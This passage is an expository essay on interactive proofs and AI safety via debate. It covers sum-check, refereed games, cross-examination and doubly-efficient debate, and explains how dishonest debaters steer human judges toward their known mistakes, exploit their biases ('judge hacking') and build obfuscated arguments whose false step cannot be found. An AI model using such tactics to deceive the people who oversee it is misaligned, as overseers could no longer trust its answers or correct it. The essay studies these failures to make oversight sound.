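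The difficulty disappears if at least one signal is available in every state. Hoefer and colleagues call this a global signal, and silence is the natural example. If silence leads to conviction under the best rule, the prosecutor can stay silent whenever he would have sent another convincing signal. The judge still convicts, because the cases in which he is now silent all come from groups in which guilt was at least as likely as innocence. If silence leads to acquittal, he can use it in place of every other unconvincing signal. He therefore has only two choices to compare.

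In games like those Grossman and Milgrom studied, the sender can make any true statement about the state, however vague. A prosecutor who can commit in advance to a disclosure rule can reach the full 60 percent conviction rate. He says nothing about guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones, and proves the innocence of the rest. If he could not commit, the judge would treat silence as a sign of innocence. The prosecutor would then have to prove guilt to get a conviction, and his conviction rate would fall to 30 percent.

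The judge can protect herself by committing in advance to the evidence on which she will convict. In the Grossman–Milgrom setting, she can demand complete proof of guilt and will then always be right. But in general, choosing a good standard is hard. She can get at least half of the best possible accuracy by always convicting or always acquitting, whichever is right more often. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee a noticeably larger fraction in every case. A global signal makes the prosecutor's problem easy but doesn't make the judge's any easier.

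### How much a better search is worth

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not show that senders with more computing power persuade noticeably better in practice. Grastien's proof shows that it can be hard to tell whether a sender can reach an exact target, but in the proof's hard cases the sender loses almost nothing by missing it. In the four-element example, the investigator's belief is 50 percent if the lawyer reports every fact and 51.2 percent if he reports the best selection. With n elements, Grastien's probabilities imply a difference of less than 1/(4(1 + 2n)), which is about an eighth of a percentage point for 100 elements.

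The prosecutor can lose much more, since an efficient method may achieve only a small fraction of the best conviction rate. But that result applies only if he cannot stay silent. Hoefer and colleagues also found easier special cases. If there is only one innocent state, the prosecutor can compute the best rule efficiently. If there is only one guilty state, he can get as close to the best rule as he likes, although the running time grows quickly with the precision he wants.

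Simple search methods can also work well. The warehouse lawyer got stuck at 56 percent by adding facts one at a time. If he starts with all five and repeatedly drops the fact that hurts him most, he reaches 83 percent by dropping fact 5, then the optimum of 86 percent by dropping fact 4. With 30 facts, he could try all of the roughly one billion selections in under two minutes at ten million a second. If the facts were independent given whether the claim is true, each would multiply the odds of the claim by a fixed amount, and he would report every fact that raised those odds. In a similar example from Wojtowicz, it is easy to make an average look high by cherry-picking from independent measurements.

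A sender with more computing power therefore gains a substantial advantage over a weaker one only if there are many facts, their effects depend on each other, and simple methods do badly on the cases that arise in practice. The hardness proofs do not establish the last condition. They also do not settle why persuasion takes so much skilled work. Wojtowicz's model assumes the sender already knows all the facts and the receiver's prior, whereas lawyers and advertisers may spend much of their time finding evidence and working out what their audience already believes.

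## A polynomial-time judge facing unlimited senders

The regulator who read the lottery record and the investigator who listened to the contractors' lawyer both had to take what the sender gave them. But a receiver who can ask questions and set rules for the answers can check some claims that she could never work out for herself, even if the sender has unlimited computing power and is trying to deceive her.

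### Questions that the prover cannot foresee

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time judge that a claim is true. They exchange messages, and the judge may toss coins to choose her questions before she accepts or rejects the claim. *The Power of Interactive Proof Systems* (Kalai, 2025) gives the usual thresholds. Completeness requires that an honest prover get a true claim accepted with probability at least 2/3, and soundness requires that no prover get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3.

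The exact thresholds don't matter, because the judge can repeat the exchange. If she runs it 100 times and goes with the majority, her chance of error is below one in a thousand.

The coin tosses are essential. If the judge tossed no coins, the prover could work out all her questions in advance and send the whole conversation as a single written proof. The judge could then check only claims in NP, those with proofs short enough for her to read.

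The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, shows what random questions add. Take the formula "x or y", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The polynomial

f(x, y) = x + y − xy

equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up its values over the four combinations of 0 and 1 counts the combinations that satisfy the formula. The correct total is 3. With 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the judge could not add them up, but she could still calculate the polynomial at any single point.

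Suppose the prover claims that the total is 4. Both parties do all arithmetic in a field of 11 elements, meaning they use the numbers 0 to 10 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11.

1. The prover sends a function of x that he says is f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The true function is x + 1. The judge checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, and x + 1 gives only 1 + 2 = 3. He therefore sends a different straight line, 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4.
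2. The judge draws a random number from 0 to 10 and gets 5. At x = 5 the prover's line gives 11, which is 0 in this field. He now has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 0, when the true value is 6.
3. The prover sends a function of y that he says is f(5, y). The true function is 5 + 7y, but its values at 0 and 1 don't add up to 0. He sends 5 + y, whose values are 5 and 6.
4. The judge draws 3 for y. The prover's line gives 8. She calculates f(5, 3) = 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, which is 4 in this field, and rejects the claim.

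The prover escapes detection only if a draw lands where his false line crosses the true one, and two different straight lines cross at most once. The first draw gives him at most a 1/11 chance of escaping, and if he doesn't escape then, the second gives him at most another 1/11 chance. He therefore succeeds at most 21/121 of the time, or about 17 percent. Katz's general bound in *ZK Proofs* is the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable divided by the size of the field, which is 2/11 here, or about 18 percent. An honest prover always passes, so the judge can repeat the exchange ten times and reject if any run fails. A lying prover then passes all ten runs less than once in 40 million attempts.

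A prover who knew that the first draw would be 5 could have sent 7x + 4. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and at 5 it gives the true value of 6, so he could have answered every later question honestly. Without knowing the draw in advance, even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot reliably choose such a polynomial.

To count the solutions of a formula with 100 variables, the judge needs a field with more than 2¹⁰⁰ elements, so that different counts leave different remainders. If the degree in each variable is at most 300, Kalai's bound limits the chance that the judge accepts a false count to 100 × 300/2¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10²⁵. The judge does 100 rounds of small checks, while the prover has to add about 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

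In principle, the honest lottery operator could use sum-check to prove that no seed produces his string, by showing that the number of such seeds is zero. An honest mortgage seller could similarly show that his pools contain no trap. But by any known general method, the operator would first have to do a calculation about as long as trying every seed. Interactive proofs therefore don't help an honest sender who has only ordinary computers, though they do protect the receiver from a powerful liar.

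Adi Shamir extended the technique to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, requires no hardness assumption. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. Kalai calls the other direction, that every problem in IP is also in PSPACE, straightforward. A machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation, one at a time, and work out how often the best prover would succeed.

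### Proofs and arguments

Cryptographers distinguish proofs from arguments, which are sound only against polynomial-time provers. A judge who relies on an argument therefore has to assume something about what the prover cannot compute.

In exchange, an argument can do things that a proof can't. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, for example, the prover doesn't have to wait for the judge's draws. He calculates each one by putting the messages so far through a public hash function, which scrambles them unpredictably. He can then write out the whole exchange by himself, and anyone can check it later.

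However, the prover can try different lies before he publishes one. In the small example, 11 straight lines have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 4, and 10 of them cross the true line somewhere. If the hash function behaves like a random draw, there is a 61 percent chance that it maps at least one of those ten to its own crossing point. In a very large field, a polynomial-time prover has almost no chance of finding such a line, provided the hash function has no weakness he can exploit. A prover with unlimited computing power can try them all. Zuckerman rejected using a hash of the current time to randomize mortgage pools for much the same reason.

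The lottery operator relied on a hardness assumption to hide his cheating. In an argument, such an assumption protects the receiver, unless she underestimates the sender's computing power.

### A second sender

Sum-check works only if the judge has a formula. In the example, she had to calculate f at x = 5 and y = 3, although x and y originally stood for true and false. Suppose instead that the disputed quantity depended on a person's opinion of whether a contract is fair, with x recording whether the contract includes a certain clause. The person could give an opinion of the contract with or without the clause, but nobody could say what that opinion would be if x were 5.

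In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that IP = PSPACE is false in general once the calculation can consult a black box. One such black box is a human judgement oracle, which represents asking a person a small question and getting an answer in one step. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to check an AI system's work against human judgement. They also show that efficient checking becomes possible again if two provers compete.

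Complexity theorists call this kind of competition a refereed game. As *Short Quantum Games* defines it, a randomised polynomial-time judge questions two provers with unlimited computing power and announces a winner. One prover argues that the answer is yes and the other that it is no. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, trace the idea to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues, who used different terminology.

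The problems the judge can decide depend on whether she can question the provers in private. If each prover sees everything the other says, she can decide any problem in PSPACE, a result that *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) credits to Chandra and Stockmeyer. If she can keep messages secret from either prover, she can decide exactly the problems in EXP, those a computer can solve in exponential time. Feige and Kilian completed the proof of this in 1997. They also showed that one round of questions and answers is enough for PSPACE, according to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010).

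Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems with a public game of this sort. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Once the systems are trained, a user can take the answer without running the debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder in this game than refuting a lie.

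To analyse the game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H. On its own, H can decide only problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. If one debater, Alice, can offer a solution for H to check, it can decide problems in NP. If her opponent, Bob, can then reply, the correct answer is yes when Alice has a statement x such that H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. Each extra statement takes the game up one level in the polynomial hierarchy. With a polynomial number of statements, it reaches PSPACE.

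### A debate about prime numbers

One example in the 2018 paper is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 64. The correct answer is 18, but Alice says 19. Under the rules, she must split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to her total. Bob then challenges one half, and she must split that half the same way.

| Range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts for the halves | Bob challenges |
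|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 60–63 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 62–63 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 63 |

Alice is now committed to saying that 63 is prime. The judge sees that it is 7 × 9, and Bob wins. Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, but because her counts have to add up, at least one half would still have had a wrong count at every split. If she had said 18 and split every range correctly, Bob could not have won, because every challenge would have led to a number she had described correctly.

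For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debate takes 100 rounds instead of six. The judge still only checks some additions and tests one number. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2⁵⁰ steps.

The same halving method works for any problem in PSPACE. A computer with S bits of memory may need around 2ˢ steps to solve a problem. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through and at the end. Bob says which half of the calculation contains an error, and Alice states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half. After about S rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. In PSPACE, S is at most a fixed power of the question's length, so Alice and Bob make only polynomially many statements, all of them short. The judge doesn't need random questions because Bob knows where the lie is and points to it.

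Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect trainable AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They argue that the judge's computing power need not be what limits the systems. They also note that halving fails for simulations with random steps. In a simulated epidemic, Alice could choose the random events so that every step was plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely. Bob would then have no single false step to challenge.

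In ordinary work, a debate might end with a fact that the judge can look up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system traces the function to show that the value is correct, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a code library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live program uses a different version. The judge can settle this by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

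### Assumptions about the judge and the opponent

Three things have to be true for the debate about primes to give the right answer:

1. The judge applies the rules correctly, which includes holding Alice to her earlier counts and letting Bob win by refuting just one of them.
2. The judge is right about every final question that the debate could reach. Here that means all 64 numbers, although the judge will test only one.
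3. Bob can tell which half is wrong every time.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much the rules can affect an honest sender's chance of winning. Two programs see an image of a handwritten digit and take turns revealing pixels to a judge, three each. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge is a neural network trained on random pixels, and it identifies the digit from six random pixels 59.4 percent of the time. The honest program wins 88.9 percent of the time when the dishonest one has to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start, but only 74.4 percent when any wrong guess by the judge counts as a win for the dishonest one.

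People may find such rules hard to follow. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who has seen Bob's weaker point refuted may still believe his more emotionally convincing one. A long debate may also be too much for one person to take in. In theory, a judge who can follow only three statements at a time can still decide a debate of 100 statements, much as an amateur can check each move in a game of Go and count the final score. But Irving and colleagues accept that people who judge this way may make more mistakes.

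People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. The PSPACE result implies that, once a judge is good enough, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people are good enough judges.

One suggestion is to make both debaters, Alice and Bob, copies of the same system, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. Equal strength is not enough if Alice can make an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

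### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge tests 63 of the 64 numbers correctly but thinks that 63 is prime. Her accuracy is 98.4 percent, yet Alice wins the debate in the table every time. At each stage, the only wrong half is the one that contains 63. Bob loses whether he challenges that half, which leads the judge to her one mistake, or challenges the correct half. If the final number were drawn at random, it would be 63 in only one of every 64 debates on average.

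An honest Alice loses because of the same mistake. If she says 18, Bob can keep challenging the half that contains 63 until she says 63 is not prime. The judge then decides against her. If both play their best, the winning answer is 19, the total the judge would reach by testing all 64 numbers herself.

The problem gets worse as the number of possible final questions grows. Suppose a program has a million lines, all of them safe, and Bob wins if he can point to one that the judge considers dangerous. If the judge is wrong about a single line, Bob can win every time, even though she is right about 99.9999 percent of lines. Testing her on 1,000 random lines would have only a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the mistake. Bob has to search for the mistake to exploit it, which gives an advantage to a sender with more computing power.

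This works only if he can predict the mistake. If the judge had a 1 percent chance of error on any question, independently each time, neither debater could gain by choosing the question. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges. In this case, three judges would cut the chance of error to about 0.03 percent, but the vote would not correct a mistake that all three shared. They also suggest finding out which kinds of question people judge badly and not relying on debate for those, but if mistakes are very rare, this could take a lot of testing.

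The handwritten-digit experiment gives some evidence that debaters steer. When the judge saw random pixels, her errors were spread fairly widely over the digits. In the debates, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. The debating programs had direct access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. Irving and colleagues think the pattern probably came from a rule that let the programs reveal only non-black pixels. Without that rule, an honest program could have shown a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one. Debate still made the judge much more accurate overall than random pixels did, so steering reduced the benefit without cancelling it. The programs' advantage was seeing the whole image, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a gap in computing power.

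*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for the risk that advanced AI systems will learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that limiting the critic to 150 words stopped one way of exploiting the judge, but also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

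The judge's accuracy on random questions is therefore a poor guide to the debate's accuracy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that limiting the error rate of the debates themselves could be enough in low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are acceptable and training continues while the system is in use. A system that could do unacceptable harm within the permitted error rate would need a stronger guarantee.

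### How much of a debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) examines how little of a debate a judge can read and still decide it correctly. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge has to read in the worst case, counting both the question and the debaters' statements. The judge can use the bits already read to decide where to look next.

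Their main method is called cross-examination. Suppose the debaters disagree about the output of a circuit with 2²⁰ (about a million) logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her values or points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate and the 3 bits that Alice gave for the gate and its two inputs, for a total of 23. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits.

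The same method can shorten any debate with a polynomial-time judge. Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have done, Bob points to a step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to prove that the problems a judge can decide with O(log n) queries, where n is the length of the question in bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a fixed, polynomial-length list of hints added for each question length.

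If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge needs at least about log₂(n) queries. Because each query returns 0 or 1, a judge making ℓ queries has fewer than 2ˡ places it might look, and these must include every bit of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that letting the judge choose queries at random could save at most about three queries.

The number of queries the method needs depends on the size of the circuit that carries out the judge's calculation. For a question of n bits, where n is a million, a circuit with n³ gates requires about 63 queries. The paper gives a figure of around 20 for a question of this length, however complex the problem is, but that is the lower limit, log₂ of a million.

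A small number of queries can still be a lot of work for a person, because a query counts as one bit whether it takes a second or a day to answer. A judge who only has to check a logic gate has an easy task and will make few mistakes that a debater could exploit. But the method requires a circuit that both debaters know, and nobody has such a circuit for a person's judgement of whether a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters cannot see how the judge decides or when the queries concern human values. They also ask whether debates between real language models would need so few queries.

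The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the million-gate example, Bob can find a wrong gate by recalculating the circuit, but in a debate about a hard PSPACE problem, finding the lie may take him exponential time.

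## Arguments whose false step nobody can find

When researchers tried out debate with people, the honest debater sometimes knew that the other side's argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call such an argument obfuscated. It has many plausible steps, at least one of which is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can feasibly find the false step.

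Geoffrey Irving and others had seen years earlier that debate might fail if the best moves were too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater using ordinary language can often create this situation deliberately, with an argument that looks much like an honest one.

### The human debates of 2019 and 2020

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe the first debates, which they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem stood in for AI systems. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means available. A judge who found the problem confusing had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The researchers thought honesty should have a large and obvious advantage, so they wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time.

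The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers from an online marketplace judged the results. The workers tended to rush, but the debates still didn't work reliably with intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them and could talk to the debaters. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Whenever the researchers found a dishonest tactic that worked, they changed the rules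 to stop it.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule that the researchers added |
|---|---|
| Evaded questions and changed the subject | Each debater lists claims and objects to the other's. The debate continues on one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. |
| Made true claims that misleadingly suggested a false answer | The debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support. |
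| Changed the meaning of a term under attack | A debater can cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent. |
| Kept returning to the same question to stall | A debater has to give up some of their score to choose the next claim. |
| Gave a probability of 99.99 percent when the right figure was 98 | Debaters score points for the accuracy of their probabilities, not just for winning. |

Changes of meaning were a particular problem once each round dealt with a single claim. In a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub with an air bubble inside it, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean only the ice, which does displace more water as it sinks, though this doesn't imply that the total displacement rises. It could also mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't increase.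 The debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the opponent had too little space to explain the trick to the judge.

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from when they made a statement. The copy doesn't know which step is now under attack. If the copies always give the statement the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If their answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Since nobody can copy a person, the researchers devised two substitutes. Debaters could replay an earlier round if an answer surprised them, or a teammate who had read only the earlier rounds could answer.

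Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In theory, it extends the problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. A debater can commit to such a solution without writing it out, because any two copies of the debater must agree about every part of it. Later protocols also use copies for other purposes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses one that uses them to make a random draw that neither side controls. Each debater gets a random number from an independent copy of the other, and the sum of the two numbers determines the draw.

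Cross-examination makes a dishonest debater stick to one argument, but the honest debater still has to find the flaw in it. Elizabeth Barnes ran into this difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one pipe than from another. She was confident that, without friction, it squirts equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use the Bernoulli principle, which says that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would go further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake.

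### How to build an obfuscated argument

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then defends each of these points in the same way.

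Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true. She then makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Together they imply F, but exactly one is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. She can split each claim in two again using another uncertain statement. After 20 rounds, she has about a million claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

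The evidence that the physics arguments were equally hard to refute is much weaker. Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to locate the flaws except by looking at every claim. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, one of them replied that they hadn't done so systematically, so another physicist might have seen the mistakes at once. But the reply also suggests that AI systems might be better at this strategy than people.

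### Ten intervals and a hidden factor

The standard example of an obfuscated argument is about prime numbers. Let x be the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. Bob can quickly show that x is not prime by dividing 2^(x−1) by x. If x were prime, the remainder would be 1. When x is 91, for example, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't show that it is 7 × 13. The Miller–Rabin test is a more reliable version of this test, and one run on a 617-digit number takes about 2,000 multiplications.

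Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she claims that no number from 2 to √x divides x. She splits this range into ten intervals and claims for each one that it contains no factor. Nine claims are true and one is false, because only the smaller of the two primes is in the range. Bob chooses an interval, Alice splits it into ten more, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge can test by division.

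If Bob could reliably choose the false claim, he could factor x by following the debate to the end. He can't feasibly factor x, so he has to guess. His chance of guessing right is 1 in 10 in each round, and 1 in a million for six rounds in a row. If he guesses wrong once, everything Alice says about the remaining numbers is true, so he loses the debate.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody knew, taken from a factoring competition. It has about 10³⁰⁸ possible factors up to its square root, so the debate would take just over 300 rounds, and Bob would have practically no chance. Alice needs no special knowledge of the number, because she only has to keep dividing the range and saying "no factor here".

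### The assumption that fails

The judge in this debate makes no mistakes. Soundness fails because Bob's computing power is limited, whereas it was unlimited in the model that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. One of Alice's subclaims is still false, but a polynomial-time Bob can't reliably pick it if numbers like x are hard to factor. Completeness still holds, because if x is prime, an honest Alice wins whichever interval Bob picks.

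Making Alice and Bob equally strong doesn't help, because finding the false part of a false claim takes far more work than dividing the claim into parts. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, where Alice can write out a complete proof that a polynomial-time judge, who may toss coins, can check. Complexity theorists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE or NEXP.

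A debate like the one about how many primes there are below 64 has the same weakness when the range is large. Bob could defeat Alice's false count because he knew the exact count for each half. If both debaters can only estimate the counts for large ranges, Alice can divide her surplus between the two halves so that neither count looks wrong. Suppose she has to invent eight primes. Each time Bob picks a half at random, he discards about half of the invented primes. After three rounds, the range he is examining contains about one of them, and after a few more it probably contains none.

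A rigged mortgage portfolio also hides its trap among many parts that look normal, but the buyer doesn't know whether there is a trap, whereas Bob is certain that one of Alice's claims is false. A court could in principle make the seller say where he put the bad assets, but Bob would learn nothing by cross-examining Alice, because she doesn't know which of her claims is false. Bob's certainty comes from the Miller–Rabin test, but the rules of the debate only let him respond by choosing an interval.

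### Rejecting arguments that one error could overturn

If the judge refused to accept any long argument that a single error would ruin, she would also reject many correct arguments. When x really is prime, an honest Alice can divide the range into intervals in the same way. A claim that a program is safe may also depend on every line of its code.

The honest physics arguments had the same structure. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of them, less than half of each already came to about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. A dishonest debater could also object that a true argument has a flaw somewhere that he can't find, which is the same objection an honest debater makes to an obfuscated argument. If the judge accepted this objection,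 no long argument of this kind would succeed.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective rule, under which a debater loses if her argument is too sensitive to errors. Suppose Alice argues that a claim is true because most of 99 published papers support it. If she says that 66 do, but most of the 99 actually don't, then at least 17 of her 66 don't support the claim. Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding one of these by picking a paper at random from the 66. If she says that only 50 do, she may be wrong about the majority because of a single paper, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only 1 in 50. The rule therefore allows Alice's argument from 66 papers but not her argument from 50.

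The measure of sensitivity, ρ, comes from a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob picks a subclaim at random with the best possible weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one, without needing to know which are false. Over d rounds, his chance of catching her is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and six rounds, that is 1 in 4,096, and he can raise it to 99 percent by repeating the debate about 19,000 times. With ten intervals that must all be free of factors, ρ is 10, and he would need about 4.6 million repetitions for six rounds. Checking each of the million final intervals once would take less work.

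Li and colleagues also prove that no cleverer choice of questions would help much if the judge's answers come from a human judgement oracle that the debaters can only query. If every step of an argument with d rounds has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the final questions are all different, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.98 × ρᵈ queries to be right 99 percent of the time. With ten branches and six rounds, this is 980,000 queries. The Miller–Rabin test avoids the limit because it uses the rules of arithmetic instead of testing one possible factor at a time. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could find a similar shortcut for human judgement.

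Under their rule, an honest Alice loses if exactly 50 papers support her claim and she has no less sensitive argument for it. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since nobody should put much trust in a conclusion that depends on 50 imprecise judgements all being right. That is reasonable for a review of published research, but the restriction is a more serious drawback in a security audit, where one bad line can make the whole program unsafe even if every other line is good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept a similar restriction in a protocol where the opponent gives probabilities for the subclaims.

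### Trusting the quick test

In the example about primes, the judge could believe Bob because he can give her a short proof that the Miller–Rabin test is never wrong when it says a number is composite, and she can check every step. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example to be a real problem for debate. The judge could also reason that factoring is much harder than following Bob's proof, so Alice's failure to find an error in the proof counts against her much more than Bob's failure to find a factor counts against him.

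But this works only if Bob has a short argument that the judge can follow. Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts are often right to be 90 percent confident of something they couldn't justify step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar problems. In the comments on their post, a reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. One of the two replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the honest debater might only be able to say that, from experience, one approach to the problem feels messy and another feels clean.

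In the debate about pipes, the perpetual motion argument was simple, and a judge might well have found it more convincing than the argument from the Bernoulli principle. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because debate is supposed to let a judge decide a dispute by checking one very small claim, without having to compare two whole arguments about a subject she doesn't understand.

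### Making the claimant show that she knows

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests another reply, which is to make Alice show that she can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. If she says that none do, he can prove her wrong by producing a factor. If she says that she doesn't know, he can ask why the judge should believe her about x.

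Bob needs test questions that he can answer and that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. These are easy to make for factoring but not for every problem. If the task is to find an input that a cryptographic hash function turns into one fixed value, Bob can't make a test question with a known answer unless he solves the problem himself. If the target value can vary, he can hash an input of his own and use the result as the target.

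In the comments, a reader objected that Alice could admit ignorance on the test and still claim to know the answer in the real debate. One author agreed that her admission would count against her only if the two problems were known to be similarly hard. The authors did not know how to state that assumption in a useful form, so they had no working protocol of this kind.

A simple version of the test would also be unfair to an honest Alice. If x is prime, she knows from the Miller–Rabin test that no interval contains a factor of x. But Miller–Rabin doesn't find factors, so she couldn't say which interval contains a factor of Bob's number, and she would fail even though her claim about x was true and well supported.

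The rules could instead require Alice to write out her entire argument in advance, in steps the judge can understand, so that Bob could read all of it and point to the false step. A reader proposed something similar in a comment on the 2020 post, and the reply was that this works and is close to how Barnes and Christiano expected to run debates in practice. But it limits debate to arguments short enough for Alice to write and Bob to read. To show by trial division that a 617-digit number is prime, an honest Alice would have to write about 10³⁰⁸ lines.

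Defending an answer can take too much computation even for much easier problems. If Alice is an AI system, she may have learned shortcuts that let her solve a problem in a million steps, none of which a person could judge. If a version that people can check needs the square of that number of steps, she has to write a trillion steps to defend her answer.

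## Debates in which the honest side must also be efficient

The 2018 analysis of debate gives the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited time. The judge does much less work than the honest debater.

Alice claims that a certain procedure gives the answer yes, and Bob disputes this. Both know the procedure, which might be a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some steps require the human judgement oracle to answer a short yes-or-no question. A real person answers when the judge consults the oracle, while the debaters, which are trained AI systems, predict what people would say. Training therefore takes up human time only for the judge's questions, however many questions the procedure contains.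 After training, no person takes part, and the user relies on Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't object.

### One disputed line

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. In a simplified version, the procedure checks 1,000 studies for clear flaws and returns yes if more than half have none. Suppose exactly 500 have none. The correct answer is then no, but Alice says yes.

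She has to write out every step. Each study takes two lines, one for the verdict on it and one for the number of sound studies so far, and line 2,001 gives the final answer. She reaches a count of 501 by calling study 617 sound when it is flawed.

| Line | What Alice wrote | What the line depends on | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,232 | 308 sound so far | Lines 1,230 and 1,231 | Yes |
| 1,233 | Study 617 is sound | The text of study 617 | No |
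| 1,234 | 309 sound so far | Lines 1,232 and 1,233 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 501 sound in total | Lines 1,998 and 1,999 | Yes |
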